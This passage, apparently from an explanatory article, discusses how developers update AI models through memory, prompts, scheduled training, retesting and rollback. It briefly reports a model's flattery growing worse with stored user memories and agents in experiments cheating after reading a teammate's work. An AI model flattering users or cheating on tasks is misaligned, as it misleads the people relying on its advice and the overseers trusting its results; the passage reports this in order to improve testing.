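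Developers can also keep the weights fixed and put new information in a separate memory or in the prompt. They can read a memory, delete an entry and restore an earlier copy. Changing the prompt is also fast, as OpenAI showed that Sunday night. But a model's behaviour can still change while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made flattery worse, and the agents in Vaid's experiments began to cheat after reading a teammate's work, without any further training. Testers therefore have to try the model both with an empty memory and with the kinds of memory it will build up in use.

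A developer can combine these designs, for example by putting urgent, easily stated norms in the prompt, leaving subtler ones for scheduled training, and retesting after both. Each retest needs some questions not used in training and some that people wrote recently, because a model can score well on an old test by keeping an outdated norm.

Restoring an earlier version of a model removes whatever the newer version had correctly learned, so restoring a year-old version would also bring back last year's norms. It also does not undo the consequences for anyone who had acted on the flattering version's advice that weekend.
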